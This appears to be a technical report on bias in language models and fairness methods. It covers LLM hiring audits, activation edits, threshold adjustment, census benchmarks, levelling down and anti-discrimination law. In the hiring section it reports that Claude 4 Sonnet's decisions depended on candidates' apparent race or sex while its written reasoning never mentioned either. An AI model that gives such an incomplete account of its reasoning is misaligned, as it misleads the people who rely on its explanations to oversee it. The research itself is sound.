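A prompt cannot overwrite what the model has learned, so one would expect more of the original bias to persist than after fine-tuning. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz et al., 2025) tested four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Falcon families on deciding which of two occupations a pronoun referred to. It measured how much more often each model chose each occupation for "he" than for "she", first when the model continued the text and then when it answered a question. Across occupations, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher.

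A high correlation means that the bias has the same direction for the same occupations, but its size can still differ. In the largest Llama model, prompting reduced the average bias from 22.0% to 9.9%, while the pattern across occupations stayed nearly the same.

Debiasing prompts gave uneven results. Without one, the smaller Llama model had a bias of 27.8%. A warning against bias lowered this to 25.8%, while asking the model to explain stereotypes before answering raised it to 29.0%. Asking first with neutral placeholders in place of the gendered terms, then again with the original terms, cut it to about 6%, but the same method left a strong correlation with the original bias in the other three models. Telling the smaller Llama model that most people in an occupation were of the unexpected sex cut its bias to 9.3%, but partly by making the model lean the other way.

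### A hiring test that changes the prompt

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), language models decided whether to interview candidates for information technology jobs. Karvonen and Marks gave each model the same real résumés with names and pronouns that signalled different races and sexes, along with one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, interview rates for Black and White candidates were almost equal.

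They then added a company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from a public careers page, as an employer might. With Meta's details, the gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in Mistral Small 24B. It reached 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Women also gained an advantage over men, usually a smaller one. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

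Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its written reasoning for these résumés never mentioned either.

The candidates and the model stayed the same, while the distribution of prompts changed. If p(c) is how often employers use context c, the gap in use is

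Σ p(c) × gap in context c.

An audit with a single simple prompt measures only one term of this sum. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, so an auditor should report the largest gap too.

Part of the change may come from a stricter standard. Mistral's interview rate was 87% under the simple prompt and 40% under the realistic one, which puts more candidates near the cutoff, where a slight preference can change the decision. But if candidates' scores followed a bell curve, the same preference would widen a 2-point gap to less than 4 points, so the added context must have done more than make the standard stricter.

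### Editing the model while it runs

Karvonen and Marks also edited the internal vectors of four open models. For each layer, they averaged the vectors for Black and White people, and for women and men, in a separate set of artificial scenarios. The difference between two averages, rescaled by how much each coordinate normally varies, gave a direction u. They then shifted every vector v to a neutral position along it:

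v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If those averages are 1 and 3, then b = 2, and a vector at 2.8 moves to 2. The edit applies to race and gender at every word and every layer.

The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the directions came from scenarios without this clue. The table shows the edit's effect on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on the share of all candidates interviewed under the realistic prompt.

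| | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interviewed before | Interviewed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this cannot fully explain the change for Gemma-3 12B. The groups were equal in size and their rates differed by at most 12 points, so moving one group's rate to match the other's would change the overall rate by at most 6 points. The overall rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit also made the model more lenient. An employer would have to readjust its standard for interviews after editing the model.

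The method requires access to a model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually lack. It runs each time the model is used, so unlike a correction made to the model before fine-tuning, it does not have to survive fine-tuning. But fine-tuning could change the directions, and a developer would then need to estimate them again.

### Newer hiring audits

The direction of language models' racial bias in hiring has changed since the first chatbots. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points in a field experiment with large US employers. Every later model either favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points, or had no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026,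 had no significant gap by race or gender.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 3.0 points, but the name changed the outcome in 15% of pairs. Some changes favoured one candidate and some the other, so they partly cancelled out in the average. The prompts included little about the employer beyond its name, the job title and the location, so GPT-5.4-mini's result may not hold with more detailed prompts.

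In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) looked for the stage of training that produces these preferences by comparing ten pre-trained models with versions trained further to follow instructions and human preferences. Their figures imply that this further training raised women's advantage over equally qualified men from about 3% to 13%, and Black candidates' advantage over White ones from 2% to 10%. It also increased the penalty for disabled candidates from about 3% to 8%.

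Further training amplified the effects of gender, race and disability, but the pre-trained models had hardly responded to qualifications either. Training multiplied the weights on qualifications by about 3.4 to 4.5, the effects of gender and race by about 5, and the effect of disability by 2.5. Gender and race thus gained only modestly in importance relative to qualifications, and disability lost some, though disabled candidates were still worse off in absolute terms.

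In another audit, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), assertive wording in job advertisements lowered six models' scores for women, and cooperative wording partly reversed this. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) found little average discrimination against minorities, but the same evidence of ability counted for more with some combinations of characteristics than with others. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit in which ties and the order of candidates mattered about as much as demographic differences. Employers who compare candidates side by side should therefore test both orders before blaming a gap on race or sex.

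### Prompts, further training and weight edits

Asking a model to correct itself can backfire. In *Self-Debias* (2026), asking Llama-3.1-8B to do so lowered its average benchmark score by 9.5 points, whereas training it to self-correct raised the average from 52.3 to 81.5. More specific guidance seems to help. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. Revision guided by these techniques, with or without training, ranked above eleven other methods on average, and the approach reduced kinds of bias it had not targeted by up to 14.8%.

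*BiasFreeBench* (2025) reports that training models on pairs of better and worse answers usually reduced bias more than training them only to imitate good answers. Editing the weights directly reduced bias further but made the models less capable in general.

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) comes closest to the original hope of removing bias once for everyone. The researchers trained debiasing weights on pre-trained Llama and Mistral models, then loaded them into the instruction-tuned versions, where they also worked well. They conclude that a model fine-tuned from an unbiased base would be essentially unbiased. But they applied the correction after instruction tuning, so the test did not show that a correction made beforehand would survive. Wang and colleagues found that group preferences were small in the pre-trained models they studied and grew during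 later training, which is a reason to doubt that it would.

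## Comparing the methods on US survey data

Fine-tuning can undo a correction made to a pre-trained language model. Threshold adjustment avoids that risk because the developer sets each group's threshold after all training is finished. Researchers long treated it as a simple baseline, but no other method beat it in a comparison of 11,000 models, mostly on US census surveys.

### The error rates a score can reach

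Each threshold gives a group one false positive rate and one true positive rate, and lowering the threshold raises both. The group's ROC curve plots these pairs. A bank can also reach the points between two pairs by randomly approving some of the applicants who score between the two thresholds. Equalized odds requires every group to have the same pair of rates, so Hardt and colleagues look for the point with the lowest expected loss that every group can reach.

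Suppose a score has three levels, and the bank rejects everyone at the lowest. The two groups are equally large, half of each would repay, and both kinds of mistake cost the same.

| The bank approves | Group 1: false positives | Group 1: true positives | Group 2: false positives | Group 2: true positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores only | 10% | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| High and medium scores | 50% | 90% | 30% | 80% |

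The bank makes the fewest errors by approving only high scorers in group 1 (20% errors) and both high and medium scorers in group 2 (25% errors). Group 2 then has a false positive rate of 30% and a true positive rate of 80%. Both are halfway between group 1's rates when only high scorers are approved and its rates when medium scorers are approved too, so the bank can equalize the odds by approving a random half of group 1's medium scorers.

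Many users would accept a small gap instead. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, find the best thresholds for any permitted gap r. They choose one point for each group from those it can reach, and minimise the expected cost subject to

|FPR₁ − FPR₂| ≤ r and |TPR₁ − TPR₂| ≤ r.

The reachable points form a polygon, and the cost is a weighted sum of the rates, so this is a linear programme that standard software solves quickly. In the example, group 2's rates stay the same whatever gap the bank permits.

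| Permitted gap | Medium scorers approved in group 1 | Group 1: false positives | Group 1: true positives | Errors in group 1 | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0% | 10% | 70% | 20% | 22.5% |
| 10 points | 25% | 20% | 75% | 22.5% | 23.75% |
| 0 points | 50% | 30% | 80% | 25% | 25% |

Allowing a gap of 10 points instead of requiring exact equality halves the cost. Group 2 gains nothing under either rule. Group 1's error rate rises, but its good borrowers get more loans, and the bank pays for the extra defaults.

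Hardt and colleagues consider this shift of cost a merit, since the bank can buy better data and a rejected applicant cannot. In their credit-score study of 301,536 people in four racial groups, a single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the highest possible profit. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds reduces profit much more than equal opportunity because the lender has to predict as poorly for every group as it does for the group that is hardest to predict.

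### Why a good score is enough

Suppose the score is the best possible one, the true chance of repayment given the features and the group. Two people with the same group and score are then equally likely to repay, even if their features differ. Take any classifier that satisfies equalized odds, and replace its decision on each person with its decision on a random person with the same group and score. Every error rate stays the same, so the new classifier still satisfies equalized odds and is just as accurate, but uses only the score and the group.

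Real scores only approximate the best score. Let d be the largest difference, at any threshold and among people with the same group and label, between the share the real score would approve and the share the best score would approve. Hardt and colleagues prove that the adjusted model's expected loss exceeds that of the best fair classifier by at most 2√2 × d. If d is 0.02 and every mistake counts as a loss of 1, the adjusted model could make up to 5.7 more mistakes per 100 people. The theorem helps explain why the method can work, but it does not guarantee that any particular model will perform well.

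The argument fails when the score is poor, and Blake Woodworth and colleagues published counterexamples in 2017. To see how one can arise, suppose half of all applicants repay, group membership alone correctly predicts repayment for 80% of applicants, and income alone does so for 78%. Suppose also that income is unrelated to group among people with the same outcome. If the model can use only one feature, ordinary training picks group. Everyone in a group then has the same score, so the only way to equalize the odds is to approve the same random share of both groups, which is wrong for half of applicants. Training under the constraint would pick income and be wrong for 22%.

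### Replacing the Adult data

Adult is a poor dataset for testing whether real datasets resemble that case. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that used the dataset. They traced its records to a 1994 census survey and rebuilt a slightly larger version with exact incomes.

The main flaw is the $50,000 cut-off. In 1994 it was at the 76th percentile of income overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A large majority of Black people and women in the data are therefore labelled as earning below the cut-off, which makes their labels easy to predict. Logistic regression is 85% accurate overall but 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% for women, even though models are often less accurate for disadvantaged groups.

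Ding and colleagues then varied the income cut-off from $6,000 to $70,000 and tried three fairness methods, including the reductions algorithm and threshold adjustment. Reaching demographic parity reduced accuracy much more when the cut-off was near $25,000, about the median income, than when it was near $50,000. The small accuracy losses that many papers report on Adult are therefore partly due to its $50,000 cut-off.

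Their replacement uses the American Community Survey, which about 3.5 million US households receive each year and must answer by law. It supplies five prediction tasks, and this comparison uses the 2018 data.

| Task | People | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Accuracy of boosted decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Public health insurance, among people on low incomes | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
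| Same address as a year ago, ages 18–35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| In employment | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| Commute longer than 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

These data are larger and newer, but they are still a stand-in, since nobody makes decisions about people based on a predicted commute. Unlike Adult, they let developers test how a model trained in one state performs in another. Ding and colleagues found that accuracy and fairness could then improve or worsen, much as in the hospital studies. From 2014 to 2018, the fairness measures were more stable than accuracy.

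### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt used all five tasks and a survey of medical expenditure. They left out COMPAS because of errors in how its data were collected, and the German credit data because they cover only 1,000 people, date from the 1970s and do not reliably record sex.

The study compared 20 approaches. Four were ordinary models: boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 combined these models with a fairness method: learned fair representations, Fairlearn's correlation removal, the reductions algorithm, its grid-search version, or FairGBM, which builds a constraint into boosted trees. Each approach was run with 50 random choices of settings, giving 1,000 models in each of 11 test situations. In the main tests, the fairness criterion was equalized odds across four racial groups.

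Earlier comparisons usually required threshold adjustment to remove the whole gap between groups while allowing other methods to leave some of it, and they started from models of different quality. Linear programming addresses the first problem by finding thresholds that leave the same gap as the other methods. To address the second, Cruz and Hardt introduced unprocessing, which takes a model trained to be fair and resets its group thresholds to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness.

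Suppose model A is 80% accurate with a gap of 20 points, and model B, trained under a constraint, is 78% accurate with a gap of 5. Neither is better on both counts. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy to only 79%, B's scores are less informative than A's. Adjusting A's thresholds until its gap is 5 points should leave it at least as accurate as B.

Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all the models on validation data, picked the most accurate one, and adjusted its thresholds for each permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point. On the test data, this model matched or beat every other model at every permitted gap, within 95% confidence intervals. The reductions algorithm took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

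Fairness methods still produced the most accurate model on three of the five census tasks, correlation removal on two and grid search on one. Cruz and Hardt infer that these methods helped by finding better scores, and suggest that extra computation may be one reason. The study doesn't cover images or text, where ordinary training may fall further short of the best possible score.

Simson and colleagues found that no method was best everywhere, based on 5,440 models trained on FairGround, their collection of 44 tabular datasets. Learned fair representations often ranked well, although it sometimes failed to run, and it lost a lot of accuracy in Cruz and Hardt's tests. Simson and colleagues applied threshold adjustment to a logistic regression and compared the methods without first bringing them to the same gap. Their ranking therefore describes what a developer gets from standard software,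 rather than what a developer can get with care, which Cruz and Hardt's ranking describes.

FairGround also includes small collections of datasets chosen because the methods behave differently on them, which makes it harder for a method to look good by luck. Nearly 60% of its datasets come from the United States.

### Images and a strong baseline

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) built NH-Fair, an image benchmark that covers four sets of photographs of people, two of skin conditions, and Waterbirds. They tuned ordinary training and 13 other methods separately on each dataset, which took more than 10,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Many of the methods designed for fairness did not reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. The optimiser, the learning rate and the pre-trained starting weights mattered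 more than the depth of the network.

RandAugment, which trains a network on randomly altered copies of the training images, gave the most dependable improvement, though it was not designed for fairness. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for the two skin datasets, where it gives AUROC × 100.

| Dataset (groups compared) | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, augmented | Gap, ordinary | Gap, augmented |
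|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (gender) | 83.76 | 83.89 | 6.76 | 6.80 |
| UTKFace (race) | 91.78 | 92.19 | 2.26 | 2.34 |
| FairFace (gender) | 66.34 | 67.69 | 0.87 | 1.44 |
| Facet (gender) | 64.25 | 64.94 | 4.31 | 3.78 |
| HAM10000 (age) | 84.67 | 84.67 | 4.11 | 4.99 |
| Fitz17k (skin type) | 88.39 | 90.15 | 2.92 | 2.51 |
| Waterbirds | 84.20 | 84.52 | 2.87 | 3.14 |

Augmentation helped nearly everyone a little, and often helped the better-off group more. The worst-off group did better on six datasets and no worse on the seventh, but the gap between groups widened on five. Tan and colleagues describe this as a consistent gain in parity, which their own figures contradict.

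On CelebA, where the task is to recognise wavy hair, a method that penalises the gap between the two groups narrowed it from 6.76 to 5.90 points, but also lowered accuracy for the worst-off group from 83.76% to 83.17%. On five of the seven datasets, this method left both groups worse off than ordinary training did.

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images without task-specific training, were no fairer as a class. Gemma 3 27B had a gap of 0.85 points on UTKFace and 5.71 on FairFace. Larger models were not consistently fairer than smaller ones. Averaged over the datasets tested, the gap grew from 3.9 points in the smallest LLaVA model to 7.3 in the largest, while in the Gemma family it fell from 10.5 to 2.1 and then rose to 3.2 as size increased. All these models are at least a generation old, so the results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

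### Who pays for a smaller gap

On tabular data, the methods usually shift favourable predictions from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged group. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, applied eight methods to 44 tasks, repeating each run 20 times. On the 32 tasks with a single sensitive attribute, the methods significantly raised the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable predictions in 64% of cases and lowered the advantaged group's in 52%. The table gives average true positive rates for three methods from earlier in this report.

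| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| Reweighing | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Adversarial training | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Threshold adjustment, from yes-or-no predictions | 66.0% | 63.1% |

Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum game. That description fits reweighing fairly well, but with threshold adjustment one group lost 4.4 points and the other gained only about 2.6. Their study also relies partly on the Adult, COMPAS and German credit data.

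They then applied MirrorFair, the method they considered best, to the disadvantaged group alone and left everyone else's predictions unchanged. Accuracy did not change significantly on 28 of the 32 tasks, and favourable predictions rose by only one percentage point more than when they applied it to everybody. However, larger gaps between groups remained, and demographic parity was significantly worse on half of the tasks. An organisation with a fixed number of places also cannot use this approach, because giving one group more places means giving others fewer.

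Fairness methods often make both groups worse off when applied to image networks. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier explanation that these networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so the harm appears only on new images. The tabular models that Chen and colleagues trained, by contrast, still had a training error of about 9%, and the effects on each group were similar in training and test data.

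### The case against levelling down

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell object to levelling down. One of their examples is cancer screening. Suppose a model detects 90% of cancers in one group and 80% in another. Lowering the higher rate to 80% closes the gap, but it misses ten more of every hundred cancers in the first group and detects no more in the second. A paper that reports only the gap and the average accuracy can hide this loss.

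They argue that levelling down does harm beyond the missed cancers. It can stigmatise the group it was meant to help, weaken solidarity between groups, show too little concern for the people it makes worse off, and waste a chance to help the disadvantaged. They propose instead a minimum rate for every group, such as detecting at least 85% of cancers, which a developer can meet only by levelling up.

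Tan and colleagues use a different test, the no-harm criterion. For every group a, the new model h must satisfy

average loss of h in group a ≤ average loss of the ordinary model in group a.

This criterion rules out the screening example, but it depends heavily on what counts as a loss. In the loan example, equalizing the odds fails the test because it raised group 1's error rate from 20% to 25%, even though the group's good borrowers got more loans. In Obermeyer and colleagues' simulation of a fairer care programme, White patients lost places, but they did not necessarily lose out if loss is measured by errors about who needed care. The criterion also treats the ordinary model as a fair starting point.

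Some philosophers reply that equality matters in itself. In *Egalitarianism Defended*, Temkin (2003) challenges a principle that many people think underlies the objection, roughly that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. On his view, a more equal outcome can be better in one respect even if it benefits nobody. An egalitarian need not accept missing more cancers, since other values can outweigh equality.

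Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, give parity a more modest role. No real system gives everyone exactly what they ought to have, so people should ask whether the departures fall mainly on one group. A gap in detection rates is then a sign of possible injustice, even if the right response is better data for the group with the lower rate. This reading seems the most useful for a developer, because it explains why the gap matters without requiring that it be closed whatever the consequences. It is less helpful when the complaint is about standing, such as when a public body visibly serves one group worse. Citizens may then reasonably demand equal treatment even if that has some drawbacks.

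### When the law forbids group thresholds

Threshold adjustment requires knowing each person's group when a decision is made, whereas many constrained models need that information only in training. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) discusses the moral case for group-specific thresholds separately from the case for random thresholds, and an organisation may have to defend both.

Federal law forbids the method in US hiring. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on similar grounds, with narrow exceptions, so most US lenders could not lawfully use the thresholds in the loan example.

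The law is less clear for a model that used the group only in training. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because of its racial results, which suggests that even a neutral-looking procedure can be open to legal challenge if an employer changes it for racial reasons. Federal pressure to reduce unequal outcomes has also weakened. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral practices with unequal effects. It did not repeal the statutes, and workers can still bring such cases under Title VII.

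EU equality law generally treats using different cut-offs by race or sex as direct discrimination in the areas it covers, including employment and many services. It allows some positive action. The Court of Justice has let employers prefer the under-represented sex when candidates are equally qualified, as long as they consider each case individually. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected an automatic preference over better-qualified candidates, which is close to what a lower threshold does. In 2011, it struck down the exception that had let insurers set premiums by sex.

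Threshold adjustment uses a person's group in every decision, so the deletion rule in Article 4a of the AI Act is a further obstacle when the group is defined by ethnic origin, religion or health. The article also creates no exception to discrimination law.

These legal limits don't apply when the groups are domains. A hospital can set a separate threshold for each make of scanner because nobody has a right to the same threshold on both. When the groups are people, a developer can still run threshold adjustment offline as a benchmark. If a lawful method is three points less accurate than threshold adjustment at the same gap between groups, those three points are the accuracy lost by not using the group in decisions.

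### What a sound evaluation reports

An evaluation should include each group's error rates before and after the change, because the gap between groups can narrow by the same amount whether the change helps one group or harms both. If places are limited, it should also identify who lost one. Evaluators should tune all the methods equally and compare them at the same permitted gap, preferably across the whole range of gaps. The comparison should include adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate model. The report should state which methods require a person's group membership at the time of the decision.

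A chosen model's effects on each group can differ between validation and test data. Tan and colleagues recorded whether each chosen model helped both groups, helped one at the other's expense or harmed both. The validation and test data gave the same result in only 49 of 90 cases. Evaluations therefore need repeated runs and confidence intervals for each group, on several datasets and, where possible, on data from a state, hospital or year not used in training.

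Interpreting the figures also requires knowing what causes a gap. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations that produce identical statistics for score, group and outcome. In one, the score uses group membership, or a proxy such as the language spoken at home, to improve its predictions. In the other, it uses only wealth, which differs between groups and directly affects repayment. Most people would judge these scores differently, but no test based on those statistics can distinguish them.
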